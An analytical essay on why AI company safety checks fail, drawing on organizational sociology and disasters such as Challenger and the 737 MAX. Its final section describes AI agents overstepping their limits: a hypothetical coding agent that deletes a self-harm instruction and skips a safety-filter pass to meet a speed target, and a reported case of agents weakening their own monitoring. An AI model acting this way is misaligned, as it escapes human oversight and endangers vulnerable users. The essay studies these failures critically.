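In November 2023 the directors used their strongest formal power and fired Altman. McCauley said in a video deposition that they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also said the directors had heard that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors failed to persuade executives and employees that Altman should go, and he was back within days. McCauley then resigned. The directors could not enforce their choice of chief executive without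 the support of the people who ran the company.

### Absent, bypassed, misinformed or outvoted

These cases would need different remedies. A sycophancy test would not have stopped Microsoft from starting a trial in India without asking for approval, and tighter control over Microsoft's access to models would not have stopped the GPT-4o update.

| What happened to the check | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
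| Absent | OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy | Add the test and say who can block a launch because of it |
| Bypassed | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval, by Campbell's account | Withhold access to the model until the approval exists |
| Misinformed | Directors heard that three GPT-4 features had approval when only one did, by Hagey's account | Send the safety board's decisions straight to the directors |
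| Outvoted | OpenAI launched GPT-4o despite the testers' unease | Record the objection and the reasons for overruling it, and allow an appeal |

A missing check is easy to add once someone notices the gap, but people usually notice it only after the harm. Toner told the court that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry". If that is right, no list of tests will ever be complete, which is a good reason to keep expert testers who aren't looking for a specific problem. In OpenAI's process, only these testers sensed a problem with the April update.

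Bypassing an approval is the easiest failure to prevent by technical means, at least inside one company. It is harder to prevent when a partner already holds a copy of the model. OpenAI would have to require the safety board's approval in the contract, or hand over each new model only after the board has approved it. Either way, it would have to be willing to delay its largest investor's product.

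Better tests of the model don't help people who have been misinformed. If the safety board had sent its decisions directly to OpenAI's directors, Toner could have seen which features it had approved without relying on Altman's summary. This would have taken almost no effort. Murati took a similar step informally when she asked Kwon what the legal department had actually decided. A company can make her precaution a rule by accepting exemptions from review only in writing from the person entitled to grant them. For a launch like ChatGPT's, it also needs a rule on which products the directors must hear about in advance, because without one, failing to tell them breaks no commitment.

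Overruling testers is the hardest case, since it isn't always a failure. Testers who could veto any model that felt odd would probably stop many good ones. But if OpenAI recorded each objection and its reason for launching anyway, it could check months later how often the testers had been right and give their impressions more or less weight. An appeal adds something only if it goes to people who did not make the first decision and who can enforce their own. OpenAI's directors formally met both conditions in 2023, but when they tried to replace the chief executive, they could not enforce the decision.

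## Why technicians hold power that the organization chart omits

OpenAI's executives and employees made their superiors give way in 2023, and people much further down an organization, with no authority over anyone, can do the same. Michel Crozier used a study of French state tobacco factories to explain how in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on French bureaucracy. The workers who repaired the machines had the most power on the shop floor.

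### The only people who could restart a machine

The tobacco monopoly ran 14 factories from a head office in Paris, which tried to settle almost everything by rule. *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* (Kuty, 1997) retells the case in detail. Paris set the output targets. Seniority determined who worked on which machine, and production workers could not be promoted to maintenance or supervision. Factory directors could not choose or dismiss their staff. Maintenance workers and workshop heads were openly hostile to each other, even though the rules left them little to argue about.

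No one could set by rule when a machine would break down or how long the repair would take. Each workshop had 60 to 120 production workers and about a dozen maintenance workers, who alone were allowed to make repairs. Production workers got their full wages only if output reached 85% of the target, and they lost money even when a breakdown caused the shortfall. They therefore depended on the maintenance workers much more than on their own supervisor. The maintenance workers protected this position by hiding the machine plans and teaching one another the repairs on the job. They also led the union.

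One newly hired workshop head, who had learned about machinery in private industry, challenged a maintenance worker who told him that a breakdown was serious and production would have to stop. After they quarreled, the workshop head examined the machine himself and found a lesser fault, caused by bad maintenance of one part. He demanded that the worker be punished, but the engineer in charge of maintenance refused to listen. The director thanked the workshop head warmly for his zeal, said there wasn't enough proof, and advised him to drop the matter.

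The director later explained that a punishment would have started a strike, that the maintenance staff could easily have paralyzed the factory, and that Paris would probably have abandoned him over such a small affair. The workshop head soon left. The director gave way because he needed the maintenance workers' cooperation. More information would not have helped him much, since he had just heard a competent account of what was wrong with the machine.

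Crozier concluded that people gain power by controlling something uncertain that matters to others. They have the most power when almost everything else is predictable, because few other people then have anything to bargain with. Adding rules can therefore increase the power of whoever does the work the rules don't cover. These people keep their power only as long as nobody can reduce their work to a routine, which gives them a reason to keep it hard to describe. Kuty notes that the factories' technical engineers tended to resist changes that might affect maintenance.

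The maintenance workers had the power to obstruct and to be left alone, but they did not decide what the factories made. They knew that their position was fragile because no rule recognized it. The setting was also unusual, with rigid careers and a management that could hardly sanction anyone. According to Musselin's *Michel Crozier* (2024), senior managers strongly disapproved of the report Crozier sent them.

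In the 1970s, Hickson and four colleagues extended the idea to whole departments. They argued that a department gains power by dealing with the uncertainties most critical to its organization, according to Newcastle University's *Strategic Contingencies Theory*. Saunders (1990), in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power*, tested a modified version on 54 administrators at five universities and found partial support. This evidence is modest, and universities have little in common with a software company.

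### Secretaries, attendants and inmates

The maintenance workers had an official monopoly on repairs. In 1962, the American sociologist David Mechanic asked how people without such a privilege, including secretaries, hospital attendants and prison inmates, gain power. He argued that they gain it by controlling access to people, information or "instrumentalities", meaning equipment and other resources. A secretary may decide who gets an appointment with the director and which papers the director reads first.

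Access gives a person power only if others depend on it. Mechanic therefore also considered how central someone's position is, how long they have worked there and how easily the organization could replace them. Skill, effort, interest and willingness to use the power also matter. Two secretaries with the same job could differ greatly in influence because one has made the effort to learn how the budget works.

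His account can apply even to an organization without comprehensive rules, such as a disorganized startup where only one person remembers how the billing system works. But it lists likely factors without measuring how much each contributes, so it cannot predict who will win a particular dispute.

### Production access and evaluation expertise

Neither sociologist studied AI companies, so applying their theories to these companies is inference. Like a tobacco maintenance worker, an engineer on call can fix a breakdown that everyone notices and few others can repair, such as a chatbot that stops answering. But software companies usually share code among colleagues and rotate on-call duty, which makes any single engineer easier to replace. Engineers as a group may still have considerable power over executives who could not restart the service themselves.

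Access to production, the live system that customers use, also gives an engineer more direct power. A maintenance worker could delay a repair and wait for others to give in, but an engineer who can edit a live prompt can change what users get without bargaining with anyone. This fits Mechanic's idea of controlling an instrumentality better than Crozier's idea of controlling an uncertainty.

Crozier's theory probably applies better to a bank or hospital that uses AI than to the company that develops it. A bank has rules for nearly everything, so the one specialist who can tell why its chatbot has started refusing customers would stand out. At an AI developer, many people deal with unpredictable problems. Even there, if internal rules leave out prompt edits, as developers' public frameworks do, the people who make those edits have unusual freedom in an otherwise regulated process.

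Evaluation specialists have power because executives have to rely on them to choose the tests, run them and summarize the results. A specialist who knows that a reassuring test is unreliable can affect a launch by deciding whether to say so. Specialists have less influence when executives have another source of information. OpenAI could overrule its GPT-4o testers partly because it had favorable data from users.

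### A model of formal and real authority

The tobacco director gave way because he feared a strike. Superiors also give way, much more quietly, when a subordinate knows more than they do. Aghion and Tirole (1997) modeled this mathematically in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Their model has a "principal", who holds the formal right to decide, and an "agent", meaning a person (not an AI program) who works for the principal.

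Suppose the principal is an executive, the agent is an engineer, and they are considering several changes to a chatbot. The changes look alike at first, and at least one is bad enough that neither person would choose at random. Both investigate. With probability E, the executive learns what every change would do, and otherwise learns nothing. The same is true of the engineer, with probability e. Each can raise their probability by putting in more effort, but this takes time.

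If the executive is informed, she picks her favorite change, which is worth B to her. If she is uninformed and the engineer is informed, he proposes his favorite and she accepts it, because on average it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, they make no changes to the chatbot.

The executive may not like the engineer's favorite change as much as her own. In the simplest version of the model, only two changes are worth considering, and one is worth B to her and the other nothing. Here α (alpha) is the chance that she and the engineer have the same favorite. In the general version, α is the fraction of B that she can expect on average from his choice.

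Her expected benefit has two parts. With probability E she is informed and gets B, which contributes EB. With probability 1 − E she is uninformed. The engineer is then informed with probability e, and his choice is worth αB to her on average, which contributes (1 − E)eαB. Before subtracting the cost of her own effort, her expected benefit is therefore:

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Let E be 0.1 and e be 0.8, so that the executive understands one decision in ten and the engineer eight in ten.

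| Who is informed | Probability | Whose choice goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | The executive's |
| Only the executive | 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% | The executive's |
| Only the engineer | 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% | The engineer's |
| Neither | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | Nobody's |

The engineer effectively decides in 72% of cases and the executive in 10%, although the executive has the formal right to decide in all of them. Aghion and Tirole call the engineer's power real authority. Approval records would not reveal this power, because they would show the executive approving every change.

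How good this is for her depends on α. She can expect 0.1B + 0.72 × 0.9B = 0.748B if α is 0.9, and 0.1B + 0.72 × 0.5B = 0.46B if α is 0.5. Both are far more than the 0.1B she would get by ignoring the engineer and acting only when she understood the decision herself.

Her formal right to decide adds little. It matters only when both of them are informed, because only then can she knowingly overrule him. Suppose she gave him that right, and he followed her suggestions whenever he had no idea of his own. If both worked as hard as before, her expected benefit would fall from 0.748B to 0.74B with α at 0.9, and from 0.46B to 0.42B with α at 0.5.

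### Why closer supervision can backfire

An executive who dislikes these numbers might study more of the decisions herself. She would gain if nothing else changed, but the engineer also chooses how hard to work. His investigation affects the outcome only when she is uninformed, so the more often she is informed, the less he gains by investigating.

Suppose she raises E from 0.1 to 0.3. The chance that his work will count falls from 0.9 to 0.7. If his own chance of success falls in the same proportion, e drops from 0.8 to about 0.62. With α at 0.9, her expected benefit falls from 0.748B to about 0.69B, even before she counts the extra hours. With α at 0.5, it rises from 0.46B to about 0.52B. In this example, close supervision is worthwhile when the engineer's aims differ a good deal from hers, and harmful when they mostly agree.

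The proportional fall is an assumption that keeps the arithmetic simple, and real engineers may care about their work whether or not it affects the decision. The general point does not depend on these numbers. Aghion and Tirole find that, in their model, the best-run company always gives its managers slightly too many people to supervise. An overloaded manager cannot interfere much, so subordinates can trust that their work will count. They note that a manager's promise to spend less time supervising would be less believable.

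Supervision can also make subordinates less open. An engineer whose preferences differ from the executive's may keep early findings to himself, because sharing them would make it easier for her to investigate and overrule him. In the model, he would share them if the decision were formally his.

Aghion and Tirole's model gives a reason to leave engineers free to look for improvements, but this reason doesn't extend to conduct that everyone already knows is wrong. They distinguish their model from cases such as embezzlement or tax evasion, in which closer checking improves behavior. An executive who worries that supervision will discourage good ideas can still check rigorously whether anyone has switched off a safety filter or bypassed code review, as someone did at xAI in May 2025.

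### The case for letting engineers decide

It can be efficient for one person to approve a change and another to actually decide on it. Suppose a company makes 200 changes a week to its chatbot, and an executive needs half an hour to understand each one. Understanding them all would take her 100 hours a week, and she would still know less about most of them than the engineers who wrote them. If she approved only the changes she had time to study, useful repairs would wait, including urgent ones like OpenAI's Sunday-night edit to ChatGPT's prompt.

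A company doesn't need to treat every decision alike. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies often leave manufacturing and purchasing to their divisions but keep central control of advertising and union negotiations, which affect the whole firm. An AI company could similarly let engineers reword an error message but reserve any instruction about self-harm for its safety officer.

An organization could let engineers act first and have a superior review their changes afterwards, which Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. The superior steps in only if letting a decision stand would do more harm than reversing it. This suits most prompt edits but not publishing a model's weights.

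Executives can look less closely at work whose results they can measure well. In the 1980s, General Electric's head office mostly left its mature businesses alone and paid their managers according to budgets. It was heavily involved in high-technology businesses, whose results were harder to measure. By the same reasoning, an AI executive could trust the dashboards on a chatbot's speed and spend her time on whether it gives good advice to someone in distress. It is tempting to do the opposite, because the dashboard is easier to read.

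### When that defense fails

In the basic model, the engineer's favorite always has a positive expected value for the executive. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that giving subordinates the final decision may be a mistake if they could impose very bad choices, which would make α negative. If an executive believed α was 0.9 when it was really −0.5, she would still accept proposals in 72% of cases, expecting a benefit of 0.748B but facing an expected loss of 0.26B. She could protect herself without understanding every proposal by rejecting any that lacked evidence ruling out the worst outcomes, but only if such evidence existed and she could check it.

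The model also assumes that engineers who have learned nothing know it and admit it, so the company makes no change. Real engineers can be confident and wrong, as Anthropic's staff were about the length limit in Claude Code's prompt. In the example above, neither person understands the decision in 18% of cases, and the executive is safe because the company changes nothing. In a real company, some of those cases would lead to changes that reach customers.

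The executive in the model sees each proposal before it takes effect. She may approve it without understanding it, but she could ask a question. The safety officer at the invented homework company had no such opportunity with Saturday's edit. Efficiency is a good reason to let an engineer decide, but a much weaker reason for not telling the person who has to answer for the decision, since a short notice takes little time.

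Even when the executive sees a proposal, she may not have time to check it. Aghion and Tirole show that the shorter a product's useful life, the less time a superior should spend investigating before accepting a subordinate's proposal. That makes sense if a mistake only makes the product less profitable. A company racing to release a model before its rivals has the same incentive to hurry, but its mistakes may also harm its users.

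An engineer's job can also be too narrow. *Organizations with Power-Hungry Agents* (Dessein and Holden, 2017) presents a related model that assumes lower-level managers are more specialized and so take less account of how their decisions affect others. The homework company's engineer fits this description because she answered only for outages and slow replies. An executive who considered only her loyalty and competence would have overestimated α.

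Finally, an arrangement can outlast the reasons for it. By the early 1990s the American retailer Sears was losing heavily on its mail-order catalog, and analysts had argued for years that it should invest in its stores instead. Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) uses the case to introduce research by Jin Li, Niko Matouschek and Michael Powell on how incentives that once made sense can leave the wrong team with too much power. An AI company might reasonably let a small product team edit a chatbot's prompts freely while the chatbot has a thousand users, and never reconsider once the chatbot has a hundred million. This can happen while everyone follows the rules, unlike practical drift, in which daily work gradually departs from written procedure.

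## How working practice departs from written safety procedure

Sears kept its old division of power on paper as well as in practice. In other organizations, people gradually change how they work while the written procedure stays the same, or they write a procedure that never had much to do with the work. Either way, anyone who approves a system because the procedure looks sound is relying on a false description. Anthropic promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it describes, but its staff can report only the departures they notice. Most of the research on why people fail to notice them is based on disasters in spaceflight, war and transport.

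### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of a booster rocket and let hot gas escape. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

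The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that O-rings had been coming back damaged for years. Its report implied that managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to the schedule. The sociologist Diane Vaughan was looking for a case of organizational misconduct and thought she had found one. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) recounts how she checked the three most controversial alleged violations against NASA's own documents and found that all three actions had followed NASA's rules.

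In 1985, for example, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters after extensive O-ring damage, and the booster project manager waived it before each of the year's remaining flights. At NASA, a launch constraint called for an extra review, and a waiver was the signed document that recorded the review and allowed an exception. Commission members mistakenly took "waive" to mean "ignore".

On flight after flight, engineers found O-ring damage, treated it as a sign of danger, analyzed it, concluded that the joint could tolerate that much, and recorded it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and after the next shuttle returned safely, the decision became a precedent for flying with the same flaw. Over the years they accepted more and more erosion. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves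 drawn up the charts that supported the earlier decisions.

Money influenced which problems seemed serious. One booster manager told Vaughan that parachutes took up far more time than O-rings, because a booster sank if its parachute failed and was expensive to lose, while eroded O-rings had no serious economic consequences.

NASA had several safety bodies that could have intervened. Vaughan attributes their failure to "structural secrecy", meaning that the way an organization divides work and passes on information can hide how serious a problem is, even if nobody conceals anything. Everyone knew about the O-ring damage. But engineers at the lowest level of the pre-launch review spent whole days arguing over thick packages of charts, while at the top level the matter was covered in two pages and ten minutes. Outside safety regulators inspected infrequently and heard about a problem only if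 NASA's engineers had classed it as serious.

Vaughan concluded that the Challenger accident came from mistake, not misconduct. People can follow a rule that permits exceptions and still make bad decisions by granting too many. An auditor looking for broken rules would have missed this at NASA, where the exceptions had signed waivers, but would have caught the Grok edit of May 2025, in which someone bypassed code review.

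The same thing could happen at the invented homework company. Suppose its assistant fails to direct a distressed pupil to an adult in 1 of 200 test conversations. The safety officer investigates, decides that the pupil's wording was odd, and signs off. The next version fails 3 times, which seems close to what she accepted before, and the one after that fails 6 times. Every version has a proper sign-off, but nobody considered whether a 3% failure rate was acceptable.

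### The Black Hawks and practical drift

On April 14, 1994, in clear weather, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft were part of an operation to protect Kurdish refugees, and controllers in a single radar plane were directing them. *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, reconstructs how the two sides came to work by different rules.

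Written orders kept allied aircraft out of the no-fly zone until fighters had checked it for enemies. The Black Hawk helicopters often flew to a town just inside the zone, so they had an official exception, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the radio frequency meant for the journey to the zone. The operation's commander later testified that his staff had told him this was a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The orders told fighter pilots to turn off anti-jamming when they talked to certain other aircraft, but Black Hawks were not on the list, so the pilots could not have spoken to each other even on a shared frequency.

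Scott Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behavior, used the case to develop the idea of practical drift. Princeton University Press, the publisher of his book *Friendly Fire*, describes practical drift as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". In Snook's account, each group adapts the rules to its own tasks while assuming that everyone else still follows the original ones. This causes little trouble when the groups rarely depend on each other. The fighter pilots depended on the helicopters' behavior for only a few minutes, during which they believed that no friendly helicopter could be there.

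Helicopter pilots testified that six months before the accident, they had complained about fighters locking radar onto them too often. They had also asked for a way to talk to the fighters, but they didn't get new radios until after the accident.

Snook's idea of drift explains well why the pilots expected no friendly helicopters, but less well why one of them was in such a hurry. The lead fighter pilot did not identify the helicopters properly, and he fired without reporting to the officer whose approval he needed. Investigators counted more than 130 mistakes, and Leveson and colleagues note that published accounts differ significantly over which of them mattered.

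The same kind of gap could open in an AI company without anyone breaking a rule. A product team might get permission to skip review for minor prompt edits. If the safety team doesn't know this, it may test only new models because it assumes reviewers are reading every edit.

### Pressure toward the edge of safety

In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997) offers a general explanation of why practice tends to move in a dangerous direction. In his model, work takes place within three boundaries. Crossing one leads to financial failure, crossing another to an unacceptable workload, and crossing the third to accidents. People constantly make small changes to how they work, which he compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push these changes toward lower cost, and workers push them toward less effort. Both pressures move practice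 away from financial failure and unacceptable workload, and so toward accidents.

Several safeguards together can hide this movement. If one lapses, the others still work and nothing visible happens, so the people responsible learn nothing from it. How far one team can safely go then depends on what other teams have already done. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Different people had dealt with its design, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and crew working patterns. Each was trying to save money or time, and none of them could see the whole operation.

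In an AI product, an engineer might delete a prompt instruction about self-harm because a filter catches the worst answers. A colleague might loosen the filter because it blocks harmless homework questions and the prompt seems to cover the rest. Both changes would look fine in daily use. People will also want to weaken safeguards to save money. OpenAI's new monitoring of training runs uses extra computing, so someone will always have a reason to propose doing less of it.

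Rasmussen doubted two common remedies. If a company widens its safety margin, people tend to use up the extra room, and safety campaigns work only while someone keeps them going. He preferred to make the boundary itself visible and let people practice working near it. This is good advice for a ship, where engineers can calculate how much load makes it unstable, but it is harder to apply to a chatbot, because nobody can calculate in advance which edit will make it dangerous. His model also predicts only which direction practice will move, not how fast it will move or how much room is left.

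### Procedures written for outsiders

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, describe procedures that serve mainly to satisfy outsiders, unlike those of NASA's engineers and the pilots over Iraq, which were meant to guide their work. They argue that organizations set up the departments, programs and rules that society considers proper because these bring legitimacy and funding, whether or not they improve the work. Such rules often conflict with efficiency or with one another. Organizations cope by decoupling: they keep the formal structure for display while staff do the work in whatever way seems practical.

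Inspection then becomes largely ceremonial, because a rigorous one would only record the inconsistencies. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat and try to ignore how many they cure. Daily work stays orderly because everyone assumes that everyone else is acting in good faith. The people involved often believe in the structure and work hard informally to make things turn out well, so this usually isn't fraud.

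Meyer and Rowan expect decoupling mainly where outsiders cannot easily judge the results. An employer, for example, has more trouble inspecting a high school graduate's education than a buyer has inspecting a car. By that reasoning, an AI company's safety reviews are more likely to become ceremonial than its work on speed, since customers notice slow replies immediately. This is an inference from a theory about schools and hospitals, and their article sets out propositions without measuring how common decoupling is.

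The remedy depends on whether a company's practice has drifted from the written procedure or never matched it. If engineers used to send prompt edits to a reviewer and have stopped, managers can ask them to resume. But training people to follow the procedure would be pointless if nobody could ever have done the job that way.

The sociologist Lee Clarke applied a similar idea to emergency plans in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He studied plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating the area around a nuclear plant and surviving a nuclear war, and called them "fantasy documents". The planners had almost no experience of such events, so the plans served more to reassure the public that experts were in charge than to guide a response. Developers' plans for AI catastrophes are open to the same suspicion, because those events have no precedent either. But practice can improve a plan, since a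 company that has rehearsed shutting down a model knows at least how long it takes and who has the password.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When US regulators certified Boeing's 737 MAX airliner on March 8, 2017, many of the officials responsible for approving it did not know that Boeing had made its MCAS flight-control software more powerful during development. One of the planes crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and another in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down until the pilots lost control.

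In 2013, a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting the MCAS software as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, Speed Trim, while still calling it MCAS among themselves. A Boeing employee authorized to do certification work for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, agreed to the plan. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

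Boeing told the FAA in early briefings that its MCAS software would activate only under certain limited conditions, so the agency did not examine it closely. Boeing later significantly increased the software's ability to lower the plane's nose. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents on these changes, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). FAA staff involved in test flights knew of the changes, but the agency's certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training told the inspector general that they did not (as quoted by Courthouse News).

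Some of the people who approved MCAS had never seen it described. An international panel of regulators found that information about the system had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a formal paper on MCAS's unusual use of the tail if it had known the full details. This is structural secrecy in Vaughan's sense, and it affected Boeing too. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it.

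The 2013 plan makes this case less innocent than Challenger. Boeing says it told regulators about MCAS by name many times and described it as new. The committee responds that the employees had been discussing how to describe the system, not whether to mention it. But no senior executives attended the meeting, and a wish to avoid extra training in 2013 doesn't prove that anyone later hid the increase in MCAS's power.

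Investigators also disagree less than they seem to about whether Boeing and the FAA followed the rules. A later inspector general audit found that both had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS, HSToday reports. The committee's senior Republicans likewise said that the FAA's process had been followed and that its assumptions needed review, according to AJOT. The Democratic staff thought that if a compliant plane could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault. The findings that documents were missing and that Boeing complied may both be correct if the process left Boeing too much room to decide which changes to explain.

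California's law gives AI developers similar room to interpret its requirements because it doesn't define "substantially modified". A company that wants to avoid a new report has a reason to call a change an extension of something old.

### Why departing from procedure can be safe

All these cases ended in disaster, so they are a poor guide to how often drift causes harm. Researchers seldom write books about departures from procedure that caused no trouble, though Vaughan's evidence includes some. Throughout the shuttle program, NASA labeled other parts an "acceptable risk" in its charts, and more than 700 parts were in the same official hazard category as the boosters. Most of those accepted risks never destroyed a shuttle. An exception was the foam on the fuel tank, which damaged Columbia's wing in 2003 and led to the deaths of another seven astronauts.

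Erik Hollnagel, another Danish safety researcher, goes further, arguing that such adjustments are usually what keeps a system working. Procedure writers can't foresee every situation, so workers fill the gaps, and the same habits of adjustment that usually succeed occasionally lead to failure. Rasmussen partly agrees. He observes that workers almost never follow instructions to the letter, and that public employees can strike effectively just by following them exactly. He also found that even in nuclear plants, operators' violations looked reasonable given their workload and the time they had.

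Rasmussen also warned that after an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a formal rule by following normal practice. At NASA, hindsight made the warnings look much stronger than they had before the launch. Some flights came back with damage and the next few without, and once damage was frequent, engineers stopped finding it remarkable.

But Hollnagel's argument doesn't justify a particular shortcut just because the shortcut has worked so far. NASA reasoned that way about the O-rings. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch and had always returned. Even if every launch had carried a 3% risk of disaster, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been 0.97^24, or about 48%. To be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%, NASA would have needed about 300 flights without a disaster. An AI company collects experience much faster, but that helps only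 if someone counts the right failures, and the homework company's dashboards counted slow replies instead.

### Telling harmful drift from sensible adjustment

A good record is weak evidence, so a company has to look at something other than the outcome. The cases suggest four observations it could make before an accident, though nobody has tested them together as a method.

| What to look at | Sensible adjustment | Harmful drift |
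|---|---|---|
| The limit at which staff would stop | They set it beforehand and keep to it | They raise it each time they exceed it |
| Who knows about the new practice | Everyone who relies on the old one | Only the team that adopted it |
| What the changes have in common | Some save effort and some add it | Nearly all save time or money |
| The remaining safeguards | Someone has tested them recently | Each team assumes that they work |

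The limit on how much O-ring erosion engineers accept is probably the best evidence of whether they have learned something or just got used to the problem. They may have good reasons to accept more erosion than they first planned for, such as a new experiment on how the joint behaves. If their main new evidence is that the last flight survived, they have learned very little.

The third observation follows from Rasmussen's comparison with gas molecules. Adjustments made under pressure tend to go one way instead of scattering in all directions as random ones do. Suppose a company logs 100 exceptions to its prompt review, and 95 of them skip a check while 5 add one. That suggests pressure, but it doesn't prove harm, since the original procedure may have required too many checks. The company could find out by fully reviewing 20 of the edits that skipped a check and counting how many fail.

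The easiest thing to check about a change is who knows about it. If someone had told the fighter pilots about the helicopters' exception, the Army could have kept the exception and the pilots would have had reason to look again.

### The Governance Inversion Hypothesis

In *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026), Victor Frimpong, a lecturer at SBS Swiss Business School, argues that regulators can make matters worse if they demand more procedures when companies drift from existing ones. Frimpong distinguishes an organization's visible governance, such as committees and policies, from its actual ability to change or stop its AI systems. Under decoupling, the two only separate, but Frimpong proposes that, with complex AI and growing regulation, adding visible governance can reduce that ability.

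Frimpong suggests four ways this could happen. New rules spread authority over so many departments that nobody can decide. Organizations set up advisory bodies that look good but have no veto. Organizations also rely more on outside suppliers, including suppliers of compliance tools, and so lose control to them. And each layer of approval slows the response to an emergency.

These mechanisms are plausible, and Crozier's tobacco factories offer some support, since their many rules left the maintenance workers more powerful. But the hypothesis is a conjecture. Frimpong calls the work conceptual and asks others to test it, although the policy section refers to "findings". The empirical study the paper cites most often, which Frimpong wrote with a colleague, reports that many AI governance jobs are advisory and lack resources. That would show that governance is weak, but not that regulation weakened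 it, since too little regulation could produce the same result.

One of Frimpong's six propositions is nearly circular, because it predicts inversion in organizations with extensive formal governance but little concentrated authority, which is close to how the paper defines inversion. The claim about suppliers has a simpler rival explanation, that a bank rents its model because it cannot build one as good.

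The older cases are mixed evidence for Frimpong's view. Information about MCAS got lost among disconnected groups at the FAA, as Frimpong would expect. But *Boeing minimized to FAA the importance of flight control system, report finds*, in The Nation Thailand, reports that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 42 employees for 1,500 company representatives, which is hard to see as too much oversight. Slowness is also not always a fault. The commanders in Iraq had deliberately written rules to slow pilots down before they fired, and the lead pilot did not wait.

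A proper test would measure control directly. Researchers could ask similar hospitals or banks to run the same drill, in which an AI tool starts giving harmful answers, and time how long each takes to stop it and restore the previous version. They would repeat the drill after a new law had taken effect for only some of the organizations. If the regulated ones became slower or failed more often than the others, that would be evidence for Frimpong's claim.

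Frimpong, who does not argue for less regulation, recommends that regulators check whether organizations have the authority, technical access and audit rights to intervene in their AI systems. Europe's Code of Practice already partly addresses this with its rule on resources for risk owners.

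## When AI agents write and deploy the changes

Authority, technical access and audit rights help people intervene in an AI system only if they know what has changed. Even an engineer may not know this after giving an AI agent a goal and letting it choose the edit.

Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, describes how developers now routinely type a short instruction, walk away, and have a finished change ready for review minutes later. The change arrives as a pull request, a proposed edit that colleagues can inspect before it joins the shared code.

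### One change, from instruction to release

Suppose the homework company's assistant slows down on another Saturday night. This time the engineer on call tells a coding agent to get the typical reply time under three seconds, rather than editing the system prompt herself, and turns to another problem.

The agent finds that the assistant reads a long prompt and that a safety filter checks every reply twice. It deletes 12 lines of the prompt and writes code that skips the second check for short replies. The company's tests, which measure speed and look for crashes, all pass. An AI reviewer finds no bugs. A colleague reads the summary, looks through the code for four minutes and approves the change. The release software then sends it to users.

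| Step | Who or what acts | What it settles | What comes apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Engineer | Replies should be faster | Nothing yet |
| Interpretation | Agent | The prompt and the filter may change | Intent and authorship: the engineer had neither in mind |
| Writing | Agent | Which lines go and what code replaces them | Nothing further |
| Review | AI reviewer, then a colleague | The code works | Authorship and approval: the colleague doesn't know why each line went |
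| Release | Release software | The tests passed | Approval and timing: no person picks the moment |

One of the 12 lines is about pupils who mention self-harm. When the engineer deleted it by hand, she could at least have told the safety officer on Monday what she had removed. Now no person has decided to remove it, since the engineer asked for speed and her colleague approved code that worked.

Interpreting the goal is the risky step, because the easiest way to reach a goal may defeat its purpose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could make the job finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, but either change might hide the evidence that the physics was wrong.

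ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. Being told to do a job doesn't normally include permission to weaken the checks on whoever does it, so it is hard to say that the people who gave the instructions authorized the change. Like whoever edited Grok's prompt in May 2025, the agents had the access to make the change but not the authority. The closest thing to an authorization was OpenAI's earlier decision to give agents that access.

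DeBardeleben similarly argues that saying the model "went rogue" in the Hugging Face breach puts accountability in the wrong place. During the breach, an OpenAI agent took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. Nobody directed each step, but people had set the agent's goal and chosen the safeguards that failed.

### How much of the work people still do

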